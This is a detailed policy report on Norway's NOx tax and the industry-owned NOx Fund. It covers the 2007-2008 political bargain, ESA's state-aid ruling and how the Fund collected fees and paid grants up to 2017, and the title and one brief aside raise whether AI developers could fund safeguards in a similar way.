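# Norway's Industry-Run NOx Fund and Whether AI Developers Could Have One

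## Nitrogen oxides, the treaty limit and the ways to charge polluters

Norway has taxed large emitters of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, since 2007. A firm avoids the tax if it joins an agreement between the state and the country's trade associations. It then pays a lower fee to the Business Sector's NOx Fund, which those associations own. The Fund returns the money to participating firms as grants for equipment that lowers their emissions. Since 2018, the participants have owed tax collectively if their combined emissions exceed a ceiling.

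The Fund had 944 participating enterprises at the end of 2024 and takes in and hands out about 1 billion kroner a year, according to the Norwegian finance ministry's *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX* (2026), a consultation paper on whether to abolish the NOx tax. A similar industry fund could in principle pay for safeguards at AI developers, such as testing and security. Whether it would work depends on what made the Fund work in Norway and how the firms behaved once they controlled the money.

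### What NOx is and who emits it

NOx stands for two gases, nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO2). Engines, boilers and turbines produce them when they burn fuel at high temperature. Most NOx is NO at first, but it reacts quickly with other gases to form NO2, which is harmful to health. NO2 can also turn back into NO, so the UK government's *Emissions of air pollutants in the UK* (2024) treats the two as one pollutant.

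High levels of NO2, along with soot and sulphur oxides, are associated with heart and lung disease, and NOx also affects pregnancies and births, according to *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av avgift på utslipp av NOX* (Grieg, Bruvoll and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of the Norwegian scheme by the consultancy Menon Economics. NOx also reacts with water and oxygen to make acid rain, which can leave lakes unfit for fish and damage trees on high ground. It over-fertilises vegetation and coastal waters. In sunlight, it reacts with other vapours to form ground-level ozone, which slows plant growth and lowers harvests.

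The damage from nitrogen oxides depends heavily on where they are emitted. Norwegian analysts estimate the health cost at 98 kroner per kilogram in towns of 15,000 to 100,000 people and 409 kroner in larger ones, in 2022 prices. They have no separate estimate for thinly populated areas and use the tax rate instead, so their figure for a ship off the coast cannot be used to check whether the tax matches the harm.

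Finansdepartementet breaks down Norway's emissions for 2024 as follows.

| Source | Tonnes of NOx, 2024 | Share | Does the NOx tax apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 32,909 | 27.3% | Yes |
| Domestic shipping | 21,252 | 17.6% | Yes, above 750 kW |
| Road traffic | 19,444 | 16.1% | No |
| Industry and mining | 12,920 | 10.7% | Yes, for energy production |
| Tractors and construction machinery | 9,437 | 7.8% | No |
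| Farming, apart from machinery | 7,056 | 5.9% | No |
| Fishing | 5,546 | 4.6% | Yes, above 750 kW |
| Domestic aviation | 5,097 | 4.2% | Yes |
| Other | 6,870 | 5.7% | Not specified |
| Total | 120,531 | | |

Offshore platforms head the list because they generate their own electricity, mostly by burning natural gas and diesel, according to *Klimagassutslipp og andre utslipp til luft* (2025), from the industry association Offshore Norge. The tax applies to propulsion engines above 750 kilowatts, to other engines, boilers and turbines above 10 megawatts, and to flares, the open flames in which oil and gas installations burn off gas. Ships on direct voyages between Norway and a foreign port are exempt, as are vessels that fish in distant waters.

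Cars and lorries fall below the tax's size threshold. Road traffic is the main source of NOx in Norwegian towns, where each kilogram does the most harm, so the tax has little effect on the air most Norwegians breathe. It was introduced to meet a national limit under an international treaty, and a tonne from a platform counts as much towards that limit as a tonne from a city street.

### The limits in the Gothenburg Protocol

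Wind carries NOx and the acid it forms across borders, and European and North American states have negotiated over such pollution since the 1970s. The *Gothenburg Protocol* (1999), an addition to their 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, covers acid rain, over-fertilisation and ground-level ozone. Each country accepted its own ceiling for each pollutant. Norway agreed to emit no more than 156,000 tonnes of NOx a year from 2010, 28% less than the 218,000 tonnes it emitted in 1990, according to the original table reprinted in Slovenia's official gazette (Uradni list, 2004).

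In February 2007 Statistics Norway (2007) estimated Norway's 2005 emissions at 197,000 tonnes, only 7% below 1990. Norway had to cut another 41,000 tonnes by 2010, roughly as much as all its oil and gas activities emitted. The agency had just lowered its estimates, and the gap had looked even wider before that. Norway got below the ceiling in 2014, four years late.

The parties revised the protocol in 2012. The amended text (UK government, 2018) keeps the old ceilings until 2020 and requires Norway to keep its emissions 23% below their 2005 level from that year. The percentage applies to the latest estimate for 2005. With the 200,000 tonnes in the treaty's own table, the limit would be 154,000 tonnes. Statisticians later raised the 2005 figure to about 210,000, so Grieg and colleagues put the limit at about 162,000 tonnes, which is looser than the ceiling it replaced. When statisticians discover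 emissions they had missed, a fixed ceiling becomes harder to meet, while a percentage limit adjusts to the new estimate.

### Techniques for cutting NOx

A firm can cut its NOx emissions by running its machinery less or by changing the machinery. In selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a chemical such as urea reacts with the NOx in the exhaust on a catalyst and turns it into nitrogen and water. Ships can burn liquefied natural gas instead of fuel oil, which cuts their NOx by 90% according to *Cutting NOx emissions*, an early account of the Norwegian scheme by the environmental organisation AirClim. Electrification replaces an engine or turbine with a power cable or batteries, so nothing burns on site. Engine rebuilding changes the combustion so that less NOx forms, for instance by leading part of the exhaust back into the cylinders.

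Some of these cuts are easier to undo than others. Firms with SCR have to keep buying urea, and Grieg and colleagues point out that a firm profits from running its SCR only while the charge on NOx is at least as high as the cost of the urea. Many gas engines can also burn ordinary fuel, and many firms switched back to it when the war in Ukraine drove up the price of gas. Energy-saving measures tend to last, because the firm keeps saving fuel whatever happens to the NOx tax.

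### How an emission tax works

Suppose two shipping companies carry equal amounts of freight and each emits 100 tonnes of NOx a year. The state charges them 15 kroner per kilogram, about the rate Norway started with in 2007. Company A can remove 40 tonnes with SCR at 8 kroner per kilogram, and another 30 tonnes by converting engines to gas at 20 kroner per kilogram. Company B can remove 20 tonnes at 12 kroner per kilogram, and each further kilogram costs it 50 kroner.

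Company A installs SCR because it costs 320,000 kroner and avoids 600,000 kroner in tax. It doesn't convert its engines, since that would cost 600,000 kroner and save only 450,000. Company B spends 240,000 kroner to avoid 300,000 in tax and makes no further cuts. Together they cut 60 tonnes for 560,000 kroner. If the state had ordered each company to cut 30 tonnes, the total reduction would have been the same but would have cost 980,000 kroner, because Company B would have had to remove its last ten tonnes at 50 kroner per kilogram.

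Economists call the cost of cutting one more kilogram the *marginal abatement cost*. Company A's starts at 8 kroner and then jumps to 20. Under a uniform tax, every firm keeps cutting while its marginal abatement cost is below the tax rate, so no firm skips a cheap cut while another pays for an expensive one. The tax also gives a company a reason to cancel a voyage that earns less than the tax on its exhaust. None of this requires the state to know any individual firm's costs.

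Choosing the rate is harder. In theory the tax should equal the damage from one more kilogram, but NOx damage varies so much from place to place that Grieg and colleagues see no single best rate. Norway instead takes the treaty limit as given and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Since nobody knows all the possible cuts and their costs, the state has to adjust the tax until emissions fall far enough. With tradable permits, the state fixes how many tonnes may be emitted, and trade between firms sets the price.

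### Who gets the money

The two companies still emit 140 tonnes and owe 2.1 million kroner in tax on them, almost four times what they spent on cutting emissions. This tax bill gives firms more reason to fight such a tax than the cost of the equipment does, and governments have three ways to deal with the bill.

The state can keep the money, as Norway does with the tax from firms outside the agreement. Those firms pay 26.94 kroner per kilogram of NOx in 2026, according to Skatteetaten, the Norwegian tax authority.

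Under *output-based refunding*, firms get the money back in proportion to what they produce. Sweden refunds its NOx charge this way. The two companies in the example carry the same amount of freight, so each would receive 1.05 million kroner. Each would still save 15 kroner for every kilogram of NOx it cut, because its refund depends on freight, not emissions. But the method requires a common measure of output, which is hard to think of for a group that includes ferries, oil platforms and smelters.

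The Fund uses *expenditure-based refunding*, in which firms get money back in proportion to what they spend on cutting emissions (abatement). A fund for the two companies could charge as little as 3.20 kroner per kilogram and pay 80% of the cost of each measure. After the grant, Company A's SCR would cost it 1.60 kroner per kilogram and Company B's measure would cost 2.40, both less than the fee. The gas conversion would still cost more than the fee, at 4 kroner. The companies would make the same cuts as under the tax, and their fees of 448,000 kroner would exactly cover the grants.

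| Use of the money | Charge per kg | Net cost to Company A | Net cost to Company B | State revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state keeps it | 15.00 kroner | 1,220,000 | 1,440,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Refund by output | 15.00 kroner | 170,000 | 390,000 | 0 |
| Refund by abatement spending | 3.20 kroner | 256,000 | 304,000 | 0 |

Both refunds cut the companies' combined bill from 2.66 million kroner to 560,000, but they divide it differently. Company A, which has the lower emissions after its cut, does best when refunds are based on output, while Company B does best with grants for equipment. The low fee in the last row is realistic. AirClim reports that when the Fund started, most participants paid it 4 kroner per kilogram and the offshore industry paid 11, while the tax was about 15.

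The example leaves out two disadvantages of the third method. A fee of 3.20 kroner gives a company much less reason to cancel a wasteful voyage than a tax of 15 kroner does, and a grant for equipment does not make up the difference. Someone also has to decide what counts as abatement equipment and what it should cost, which is not necessary with a plain tax or a refund by output.

The choice between these charges is also a question of fairness. The *polluter-pays principle* holds that polluters, not the public, should bear the costs of pollution. A tax that the state keeps satisfies it fully, because firms pay for their cuts and then pay again for each kilogram they still emit. With either refund, the firms as a group pay only for the cuts. They owe the public nothing for the remaining 140 tonnes, which do as much harm as before. Grieg and colleagues make the same distinction between permits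 that the state auctions, which work like a tax, and permits that it gives away, which leave the money with the firms.

A fund that pays for equipment also faces the problem of *additionality*, which is whether a measure it subsidised would have gone ahead without the subsidy. If a shipowner was already going to replace an old engine next year, a grant for the new engine does not reduce emissions any further. If the grant brings the purchase forward by three years, the fund can fairly take credit for only three years of lower emissions. An engineer can measure an engine's emissions before and after the work, but not what the owner would have done without the grant. Finansdepartementet cautions that support for a project does not mean that the support brought it about, referring to the Fund's own count of 441 measures completed from 2018 to 2024.

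*Capture* means steering a public rule or body towards the interests of the firms it is meant to restrain. Industry control of the Fund does not by itself prove capture, since the state agreed to that control openly and kept the power to tax. Better evidence would be an emissions target that the firms were going to meet anyway, or grants that mostly paid for ships they had already decided to buy.

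## 2001 to 2008: how a state tax became an agreement with industry

### The sulphur fund

Norwegian industry had replaced a pollution tax with its own fund once before. In 2001 the country emitted 25,400 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which the Gothenburg Protocol also limits, and 57% came from industry. The government proposed to raise its sulphur tax from 3 to 6 kroner per kilogram. The process industry offered a deal instead, according to *Veikart for prosessindustriens SO2-utslipp*, a plan by the Federation of Norwegian Industries (Norsk Industri). This industry includes smelters, refineries and cement works. Its trade association and the environment ministry signed a letter of intent in December 2001. The state dropped the tax for these companies, and they set up a foundation to pay for cleaning equipment.

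The companies promised to emit at least 5,000 tonnes less in 2010 than in 1999. The foundation's chair, Brevik (2019), writes in *Prosessindustriens Miljøfond* that the resulting limit was 11,700 tonnes and that the agreement was not legally binding and carried no sanctions.

Each company pays the foundation for every kilogram of sulphur dioxide it emits. The foundation covers up to 80% of a project's cost and gives priority to projects that remove the most sulphur per krone. It holds back a quarter of each grant until an outside firm has verified the result. In return, the environmental authorities do not tighten an individual plant's permit just to lower the national total, though they can still do so because of local pollution or legal standards for technology.

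By the spring of 2011 it was clear that the companies had met their target. They paid the foundation 450 million kroner from 2002 to 2019, and Norsk Industri calculates that the tax would have cost them 1,440 million. The trade magazine Stainless Steel World had reported at the start that they would pay the foundation as much as they had paid under the tax, which was then 3.09 kroner per kilogram.

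The foundation's share of the fall in emissions is harder to establish. Norsk Industri credits the foundation with about 5,000 tonnes a year, but that figure covers 16 projects, most of which were completed after 2010 or were still being planned. These projects cannot explain the whole cut due by 2010. The limit applied to total emissions, so both plant closures and new filters helped to meet it. National emissions fell by 9% in 2002, and Statistics Norway's *Sulphur emissions reduced by 9 per cent* (2003) attributes this mainly to lower activity in parts of manufacturing. Statistics Norway's *Sulphur emissions reduced since 1990* (2004) reports that the fall was enough to bring Norway down to its treaty limit. The first project on the foundation's list, at the Mongstad refinery, dates from 2003, the year after that fall.

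When the government turned to NOx in 2006, industry could point to the sulphur fund, which had been operating for four years. The fund's target was not yet due, so its results were still unproven.

### The tax of January 2007

The government chose a tax after other policies had achieved little for years. Riksrevisjonen (2008), Norway's Office of the Auditor General, found that the ministries had never agreed on a plan for meeting the NOx limit. The environment ministry blamed strong and conflicting interests among the sectors. The trade ministry opposed special Norwegian emission limits for ships. When the state approved new oil and gas fields, it generally demanded no more than the oil companies had proposed. The petroleum ministry denied giving the companies too much influence and said it had made its own assessments.

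Subsidies had not worked well either. Since 1996 a state programme called NOxRED had given shipowners grants for equipment that lowered their ships' NOx emissions. By 2006 it could have cut emissions by at most 2,100 tonnes a year, when domestic ships and fishing vessels emitted roughly 70,000 tonnes. Owners sold some of the ships abroad, and some of the equipment went out of use because it was costly to run and owners got no reward for running it.

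The government proposed the NOx tax in its budget for 2007. *Budsjett-innst. S. nr. 1*, the parliamentary finance committee's report on that budget, summarises the reasoning. When Norway ratified the Gothenburg Protocol in 2002, officials thought the most expensive cuts it needed would cost 10 to 20 kroner per kilogram. By 2006 they expected up to 50 or 60 kroner. The government still proposed a tax of 15 kroner per kilogram. It estimated that this would cut NOx emissions by up to 25,000 tonnes and warned that the rate might have to rise before 2010. The finance ministry later told the auditors that it had started low partly to give firms time to adapt.

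The tax covered about 55% of Norway's NOx emissions. For practical reasons, the government began with the larger sources, including diesel trains. According to AirClim, foreign ships owed the tax in Norwegian territorial waters, while Norwegian ships owed it up to 250 nautical miles from the coast. The government exempted direct voyages and flights abroad, as well as heritage ships and museum railways.

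A firm that knew its actual emissions paid tax on those. Otherwise it estimated them by multiplying its activity, such as the fuel it burned, by an emission factor for the particular machine. If it had no such factor, it used a standard value for that type of machine. Many firms had no measuring equipment when the tax began, so the committee's majority wanted them to be able to reclaim any overpayment for 2007 once they had measurements.

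The government also planned to hand back 405 million kroner in the first year. Part of this would cover the higher cost of the ferries, trains and regional flights that public authorities bought from private operators, and part would fund more NOxRED grants, including a new programme for fishing vessels. The oil and gas industry faced the largest bill, at 800 to 900 million kroner a year, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate presentation *Status innføring av NOx avgift* (Fosse, 2007). The authorities issued the detailed rules on 20 December 2006, and the tax took effect on 1 January 2007.

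### What industry wanted and what Parliament gave it

The government's original proposal had no exemption for firms that signed an agreement. Business groups campaigned for one while Parliament was considering the budget. They argued that agreements and a fund could cut emissions as much as a tax at a lower cost to firms. They also asked Parliament to delay the tax until July 2007. The oil industry said it could accept a tax only if the state spent the revenue on cutting NOx.

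The seafood industry's association, now called Sjømat Norge, said in a 2008 statement that it had long worked with the Confederation of Norwegian Enterprise (NHO) and other associations to let firms pay into a fund instead of paying the tax. It complained that the tax revenue had so far gone straight to the treasury without funding any emission cuts. The association overlooked the incentive that the tax itself gives firms to cut emissions, but its complaint shows that the associations wanted the money their members paid to be returned to them.

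The three governing parties, Labour, the Socialist Left and the Centre Party, had a majority in Parliament. They kept the tax and its starting date, but added an exemption for emission sources covered by an environmental agreement with the state. The committee report set out what they expected of such an agreement:

- It had to cut emissions at least as much as the tax would over time, with a fixed number of tonnes and a deadline.
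- It had to include strict penalties.
- Everyone who owed the tax had to be able to join.
- The exemption would be temporary, and the state had no duty to sign anything.

The majority refused to delay the tax. They argued that a delay would make the 2010 limit more expensive to meet, and that the tax would push firms either to cut emissions or to agree quickly to binding commitments. The Conservatives and the Progress Party opposed the tax and wanted the government to negotiate an agreement first and report back in the spring. The Christian Democrats also opposed the tax, while the Liberals supported both the tax and the exemption.

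The tax was already in force during the negotiations, so every month without an agreement cost the associations' members money. If Parliament had waited for an agreement before imposing the tax, the members would have gained from negotiating slowly.

The finance ministry told Riksrevisjonen that Parliament had changed the basis of the tax by adding the exemption, and that the ministry had not assessed the exemption's consequences beforehand. The auditors criticised how the government had prepared the tax, including its study of alternatives and of the effects on business. The ministry considered its work on the original proposal sufficient.

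### Why 2007 was not a test of a pure tax

Grieg and colleagues reject 2007, when there was a NOx tax and no agreement, as a comparison for the years that followed. Before the tax began, the authorities had made clear that an agreement would follow in 2008, though they had not formally committed themselves. A firm that expected grants from a fund therefore had reason to wait before cutting its emissions.

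Suppose a shipowner could buy equipment for 2 million kroner that would remove 50 tonnes of NOx a year. Installing it at the start of 2007 would save 750,000 kroner in tax that year. If the owner waited until 2008, they would have to pay that tax, but a fund might then cover part of the purchase. Leaving interest aside, waiting would be cheaper if the grant exceeded 37.5% of the price, and the Fund ended up paying as much as 75%.

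State grants could also give firms a reason to wait. The committee's majority warned that firms that had already received state compensation for NOx equipment could not join an agreement. A fishing company that took a NOxRED grant in 2007 therefore risked losing its chance of an exemption.

Shipyards could not serve every firm at once. The majority proposed a refund for firms that had booked an installation by 1 July 2007. Once the equipment was installed, they would get back the extra tax they had paid since January for not having it. This gave firms a reason to order early but did not lower the price of the equipment.

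The finance ministry believed the exemption and the negotiations had probably made the tax less effective than it had predicted. That is plausible, but one year would have been a short trial even without the exemption. Weak results in 2007 would not show that a lasting tax of 15 kroner fails, or how much better the Fund did.

### The bargain of 14 May 2008

The environment ministry signed the first agreement with 14 associations on 14 May 2008. The associations represented shipowners, fishermen, airlines, oil companies, heavy industry, district heating plants and hotels. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) decides whether Norwegian tax exemptions are lawful state aid. Its decision approving this exemption (ESA, 2008) gives the most detailed account of the agreement's terms.

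The associations promised measures that would lower annual emissions by 30,000 tonnes, from an estimated 128,000 to 98,000. This was about three quarters of the 39,000 tonnes that still separated Norway from its treaty limit in 2006. Most of the work came at the end:

| Year of the commitment | Cut in annual emissions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,000 tonnes | First quarter of 2009 |
| 2009 | 4,000 tonnes | First quarter of 2010 |
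| 2010 | 24,000 tonnes | 17,000 by the first quarter of 2011, the rest by the end of 2011 |

The associations do not emit NOx, so each firm had to sign a separate participant agreement, in which it promised to pay the Fund, report its emissions, draw up a plan for cutting them within two years and carry out measures. The Fund could fine or expel a firm that broke its promises, and an expelled firm owed the full tax from that day. Firms that had installed equipment had to keep it working until at least the end of 2012.

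The state would give up as much as 1.6 billion kroner a year in tax revenue if every eligible firm joined. It also gave up control of the money firms would pay instead. The associations set up the Fund, its board decided the fees, and the state had no right to give it instructions. The state's pollution control authority would check the reports, and the environment ministry would decide whether the associations had kept their promise.

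If the associations achieved less than 90% of the cut required for a year, every participant owed a share of the tax equal to the share of the cut that was missing. Had they achieved 60% in 2008, when the tax was 15.39 kroner per kilogram, each firm would have owed 40% of it, or 6.16 kroner per kilogram. The associations could make up a shortfall of 10% or less the following year, but for the 2010 commitment, any shortfall triggered the tax.

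A firm's fee and tax together also could not exceed the ordinary tax. In the example, an oil company that had already paid a fee of 11 kroner would have owed only 4.39 kroner in tax, not 6.16. A firm that joined therefore could not pay more per kilogram than if it had stayed outside, and it would probably pay much less. About 450 firms had signed up by 1 July 2008.

The environment minister told the auditors that the agreement would deliver the necessary cuts and burden business less than a pure tax. It is doubtful that the agreement was also more ambitious than the tax. The government estimated that the tax would cut 25,000 tonnes of NOx by 2010, while the associations had to cut only 23,000 tonnes by early 2011 and 30,000 by the end of that year. Their target also included emissions from industrial processes, which the tax did not cover.

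AirClim reports that the parties lowered the 30,000-tonne target after new data showed that earlier calculations had exaggerated emissions from ships. Grieg and colleagues put the new target at 18,000 tonnes, and the target for 2010 at 12,000 instead of 24,000. If the old figures overstated what ships emitted, they also overstated how much new equipment on ships would cut emissions, so a lower target did not necessarily mean less work for the firms.

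### Why the exemption was state aid

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, where a state may not favour particular firms with public money unless the aid meets certain conditions. Norway notified ESA of the exemption on the day it signed the agreement, and could not apply the exemption until ESA approved it.

ESA was assessing the tax exemption, not the Fund's grants. The finance committee's majority had insisted that any fund stay outside the tax system so that its payments would not count as state money. This separation allowed much larger grants than the state's own NOxRED programme, which could cover only 30% of a shipowner's extra costs, or 40% for small and medium-sized firms. Norsk Industri also considers it an advantage that private funds can pay a larger share than the state-aid rules allow.

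ESA found that the exemption met all four parts of the definition of state aid.

| Test | ESA's finding |
|---|---|
| Does it give firms an economic advantage? | Yes. It frees them from a tax they would normally pay. |
| Does it use state resources? | Yes. Giving up tax revenue has the same effect as spending it. |
| Does it favour certain firms? | Yes. The ministry can choose with whom it signs an agreement. |
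| Can it distort competition and affect trade? | Yes. Shipping and oil companies compete with firms in other countries. |

Norway argued that the exemption did not favour certain firms, because every sector that paid the tax could join. ESA replied that the law did not say when the state had to accept an agreement. It cited the page of the finance committee's report where the majority had stressed that the state had no duty to sign. Parliament had wanted to give the government discretion in the negotiations, and that discretion was part of the reason the exemption counted as state aid.

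State aid can still be lawful. ESA first asked whether the exemption would help the environment without undermining the purpose of the tax. It accepted that firms could pool their money for equipment they could less easily afford alone. The tax would keep its purpose because the firms would owe tax in proportion to any shortfall against the target.

ESA then asked whether the aid was necessary. The exemption had to be open to competing firms on equal terms, a condition met once the state had signed. The full tax also had to raise production costs substantially, and firms had to be unable to pass those costs on without losing significant sales. ESA reasoned that Norwegian firms sell in international markets where they cannot set the price. It took the lobbying against the tax as further evidence, because firms that could easily pass the tax on would have had little reason to fight it.

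This part of the decision is weak. Firms may oppose a tax even when they can pass much of it on. ESA also conceded in a footnote that a tax of 15 kroner seemed to have an insignificant effect on production costs in the highly profitable oil and gas sector. Oil companies still got the exemption. ESA assessed the scheme as a whole and did not require each sector to show that it needed help.

The last major test was proportionality. Under ESA's guidelines, firms had to pay at least 20% of an environmental tax unless they signed an agreement that would do as much for the environment as paying that share. Norway's studies predicted that the full tax would cut NOx emissions by 16,555 to 26,500 tonnes by 2010. ESA concluded that a fifth of the tax would achieve far less than the 30,000 tonnes promised in the agreement. The test was easy to pass because it compared the agreement with a tax of about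 3 kroner per kilogram. ESA did not have to decide whether the agreement was better than the full tax Parliament had adopted.

An agreement of this kind also had to meet some practical conditions:

- **Targets:** The agreement had to set targets and a timetable. ESA accepted the yearly cuts.
- **Monitoring:** Someone independent had to check the results. The pollution control authority would review the reports.
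- **Revision:** The parties had to review the agreement as technology changed. ESA accepted a single evaluation before May 2010 because the exemption lasted only three years.
- **Penalties:** There had to be effective penalties. ESA considered the threat of tax for all participants a clear deterrent, along with the Fund's power to fine and expel firms.

Norway also assured ESA that firms would not combine the exemption with other state aid. On 16 July 2008 ESA decided not to object, and reminded Norway to report every year on the scheme and its beneficiaries. The approval covered the exemption only for 2008 to 2010. Norway had to return to ESA for later periods, as it did before ESA's 2018 and 2024 decisions (EFTA Surveillance Authority, 2018; EFTA Surveillance Authority, 2024).

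## 2008 to 2017: how the Fund collected fees and paid for equipment

### Who runs the Fund

The trade associations founded the Fund on 21 May 2008, a week after signing the first agreement, according to the company profile *Næringslivets NOx-fond (forening)*. The profile lists five employees in 2025. The Fund is a non-profit association with a board and a technical committee. It had 14 owners until KS Bedrift, which represents companies owned by municipalities, joined as the 15th with the second agreement.

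Such a small staff could not assess hundreds of engines and furnaces, so the Fund hired DNV, a Norwegian company that classifies and inspects ships. DNV describes its tasks as judging each application, recommending how much to pay and which projects to prioritize, and checking afterwards that the equipment works. DNV is independent of the firms that receive the grants, but it works for the Fund and is also checking its own earlier advice when it verifies a project.

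The text of the second agreement, Miljøverndepartementet's *Miljøavtale om reduksjon av NOx-utslipp for perioden 2011-2017* (2010), gives the state no right to a seat on the Fund's governing bodies. The state can ask to see the accounts. Decisions were divided as follows:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The rate of the NOx tax | Parliament |
| The fee, up to the level of the tax | The Fund's board |
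| Which projects got grants, and how much | The Fund's board, advised by DNV |
| Expelling a firm | The Fund |
| The target for cutting emissions | The environment ministry and the associations, by negotiation |
| Whether the associations had met the target | The state's pollution control authority, from 2011 |
| Whether the tax exemption was lawful state aid | ESA |

Expulsion is a strong power for a private association to have, because an expelled firm loses its tax exemption. Under the second agreement, the firm could not argue before the tax authorities that the Fund had expelled it wrongly.

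From 2013 the ministry could demand new talks on the target if it thought Norway would otherwise miss its treaty obligations. If the ministry and the associations did not agree within four months, either side could end the agreement, and firms would owe the tax from the following month. The associations would then have to spend the remaining money on cutting NOx, and their members could not close the Fund and share out its capital.

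### Joining, reporting and paying

Suppose a cargo ship sailing between Norwegian ports burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and emits 50 kilograms of NOx per tonne of fuel, or 50 tonnes a year. In 2008 the tax on these emissions would have been 769,500 kroner. As a participant, the shipowner pays the Fund 4 kroner per kilogram, or 200,000 kroner. An oil company with the same emissions pays 11 kroner per kilogram, or 550,000 kroner.

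To get the lower rate, the owner signs the participant contract and receives a certificate. The contract requires loyalty to the Fund and its decisions, as well as the payments, reports, plans and measures described earlier. The NOx Fund's *Participant Agreement to the Environmental Agreement on NOx 2018–2025*, the 2018–2025 version of the contract, does not let a firm withdraw on its own or reclaim money it has paid in.

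The promise to carry out measures is limited. In its annual report for 2016, NOx-fondet (2017), as the Fund is called in Norwegian, mentions only a duty to consider them. Under the 2018 contract, a firm's plan must include a measure only if the measure pays for itself within three years, counting the grant and valuing each kilogram of NOx at the full tax rate. However, once the Fund approves a grant on the terms the firm asked for, the firm must carry out the measure.

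Every quarter, shipowners reported their ships' emissions and paid the fee. An error in a ship's emission factor changed the bill as much as an error in its fuel figures, so the Fund paid up to 80% of the cost of measuring a ship's actual emissions. By early 2017 it had supported 648 measurements, all by firms officially approved to do them.

These measurements also mattered to the state, because the second agreement obliged the associations to help supply data for Norway's emission statistics. The associations' members had a direct interest in those figures, since better data on ships had already led to a lower target in the first agreement.

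According to NOx-fondet, state tax auditors mostly checked whether a firm and its ships belonged to the Fund, and rarely examined the emission figures behind its quarterly reports. The Fund itself visited eight companies in 2016, after telling them well in advance. It found no large errors, but eight announced visits among more than 900 participants are weak evidence that the rest reported correctly.

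The number of participants rose from 490 in 2008 to 938 at the end of 2016. By then nearly every business that owed the tax had joined, apart from a few ships only briefly in Norwegian waters. State bodies such as the armed forces continued to pay the tax. The board kept the fees at 4 and 11 kroner until the end of 2017, while Parliament raised the tax to 21.59 kroner. The lower fee thus fell from 26% of the tax to 19%. From 2008 to 2016 the Fund collected almost 5.8 billion kroner.

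### From application to payment

In 2016 the shipowner applies for a grant towards an SCR system that costs 5.5 million kroner. The supplier promises the system will remove 90% of the ship's NOx, or 45 tonnes a year. DNV often lowers such figures to 70% because the system will sometimes run badly or stop, so here it expects a cut of 35 tonnes a year. The Fund pays 125 kroner per kilogram for SCR on ships, so the board approves a grant of up to 4,375,000 kroner. The whole process takes about six weeks.

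The owner then must install and pay for the system before receiving any money. Afterwards, the owner submits the bills, the fuel consumption, and exhaust measurements from before and after the work. For SCR, DNV also uses the amount of urea the ship has consumed, which shows whether the crew has been running the system. DNV checks the results over 3 to 12 months of operation.

DNV finds that the system removes 64% of the NOx, the average for the SCR projects it had verified by early 2017. That is a cut of 32 tonnes, so the Fund pays 4 million kroner instead of 4,375,000. The owner pays the remaining 1.5 million and saves 128,000 kroner a year in fees.

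Since a firm lost money if its equipment did worse than planned, most applicants made cautious estimates. This also helped the Fund predict how much its money would achieve. The Fund published the amount of each grant and the names of the firm and the supplier, though a firm could ask it to delay publication until the work was finished.

By the end of March 2017 the Fund had received 1,871 applications. DNV had fully verified 884 projects and provisionally verified 23, and another 159 had been promised a grant. The remaining 805 had failed or dropped out. Some owners had cancelled a ship or moved it out of Norwegian waters, and others had found that the project would not pay even with a grant.

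During the second agreement, a firm could apply after it had already installed the equipment. NOx-fondet cites these late applications as one reason some cuts entered its accounts years after the work was done. When a firm applies late, nobody can tell whether it would have bought the equipment anyway. The Fund's later guideline, *Application for financial support under the NOx Agreement 2018–2025* (2020), rules out support once a firm has signed a contract for the equipment, unless the contract depends on the grant.

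Some equipment costs money to run after it is installed. From October 2010 the Fund paid 2.50 kroner per kilogram of urea solution, up to 90% of the price, and by the end of 2016 it had spent 92 million kroner on this. It also required ships with SCR to measure their emissions again every five years. Owners who bought equipment with the state's older NOxRED grants had no such reward for running it.

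### Limits on the grants

The Fund capped each grant at a fixed amount per kilogram of NOx or a fixed share of the cost, whichever was less. During the first agreement the highest share was 75%, according to AirClim. The rates for the second agreement come from the annual report for 2016 and three talks by two heads of the Fund: Høibye's *The Norwegian NOx Fund* (2012), Johnsen's *The Norwegian NOx Fund* (2013), and Johnsen's later *Emission reductions through the Norwegian NOx Fund*.

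| Type of measure | 2012–2013 | About 2015 | From 3 November 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery power on ships | Not listed | 300 kroner per kg | 375 or 500 kroner per kg |
| Gas-powered ships | €44 per kg | 200 kroner per kg | 375 kroner per kg |
| Engine modification | €28 per kg | 200 kroner per kg | 250 kroner per kg |
| SCR on ships | €13 per kg | 100 kroner per kg | 125 kroner per kg |
| Highest share of the cost | 80%, but 60% for SCR | 80% | 80% |

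A euro was worth roughly 7.5 kroner in 2013, so €13 was about 100 kroner. The kilograms in the table are those a measure removes in one year. A firm would receive a grant of 125 kroner per kilogram only once but would owe a tax of 21 kroner per kilogram every year, so the grant was not worth six times the tax.

The Fund promised 42 million kroner toward connecting the drilling rig Maersk Invincible to electricity from shore, which cost 62 million and would cut the rig's emissions by 168 tonnes a year. The limit on the share of the cost would have allowed 49.6 million, but the limit of 250 kroner per kilogram allowed only 42 million.

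For the cargo ship Høydal, the limit on the share of the cost was tighter than the limit per kilogram. Its gas engine cost €3.6 million more than an ordinary one and cut NOx emissions by 90 tonnes a year. At €44 per kilogram, the Fund could have paid almost €4 million, more than the engine's whole extra cost. It paid €2.8 million, which Johnsen rounds to 80%. The figures for the tanker Bit Viking fit the limit less well. In the same talk, Johnsen gives a grant of €6.1 million and a cost of €7.2 million, and also calls this 80%, although it is 85%.

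The board raised the rates in November 2015 because the old ones no longer attracted enough projects. Prices had gone up, and firms had already made many of the cheapest cuts. Rebuilt engines, for example, accounted for 24% of the verified cuts under the first agreement but only 7% under the second. In 2016 the board also dropped a ceiling of 100 million kroner per firm.

The Fund paid a higher rate for gas than for SCR because it wanted to build up a market for gas-powered ships and expected them to run on gas for as long as they sailed. In 2008 only three Norwegian ships other than ferries ran on gas. By March 2017 the Fund had promised almost 2.1 billion kroner to 69 ships, about 270 kroner for each kilogram of NOx they would avoid in a year. But many owners later switched back to ordinary fuel.

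### Cuts that the law already required

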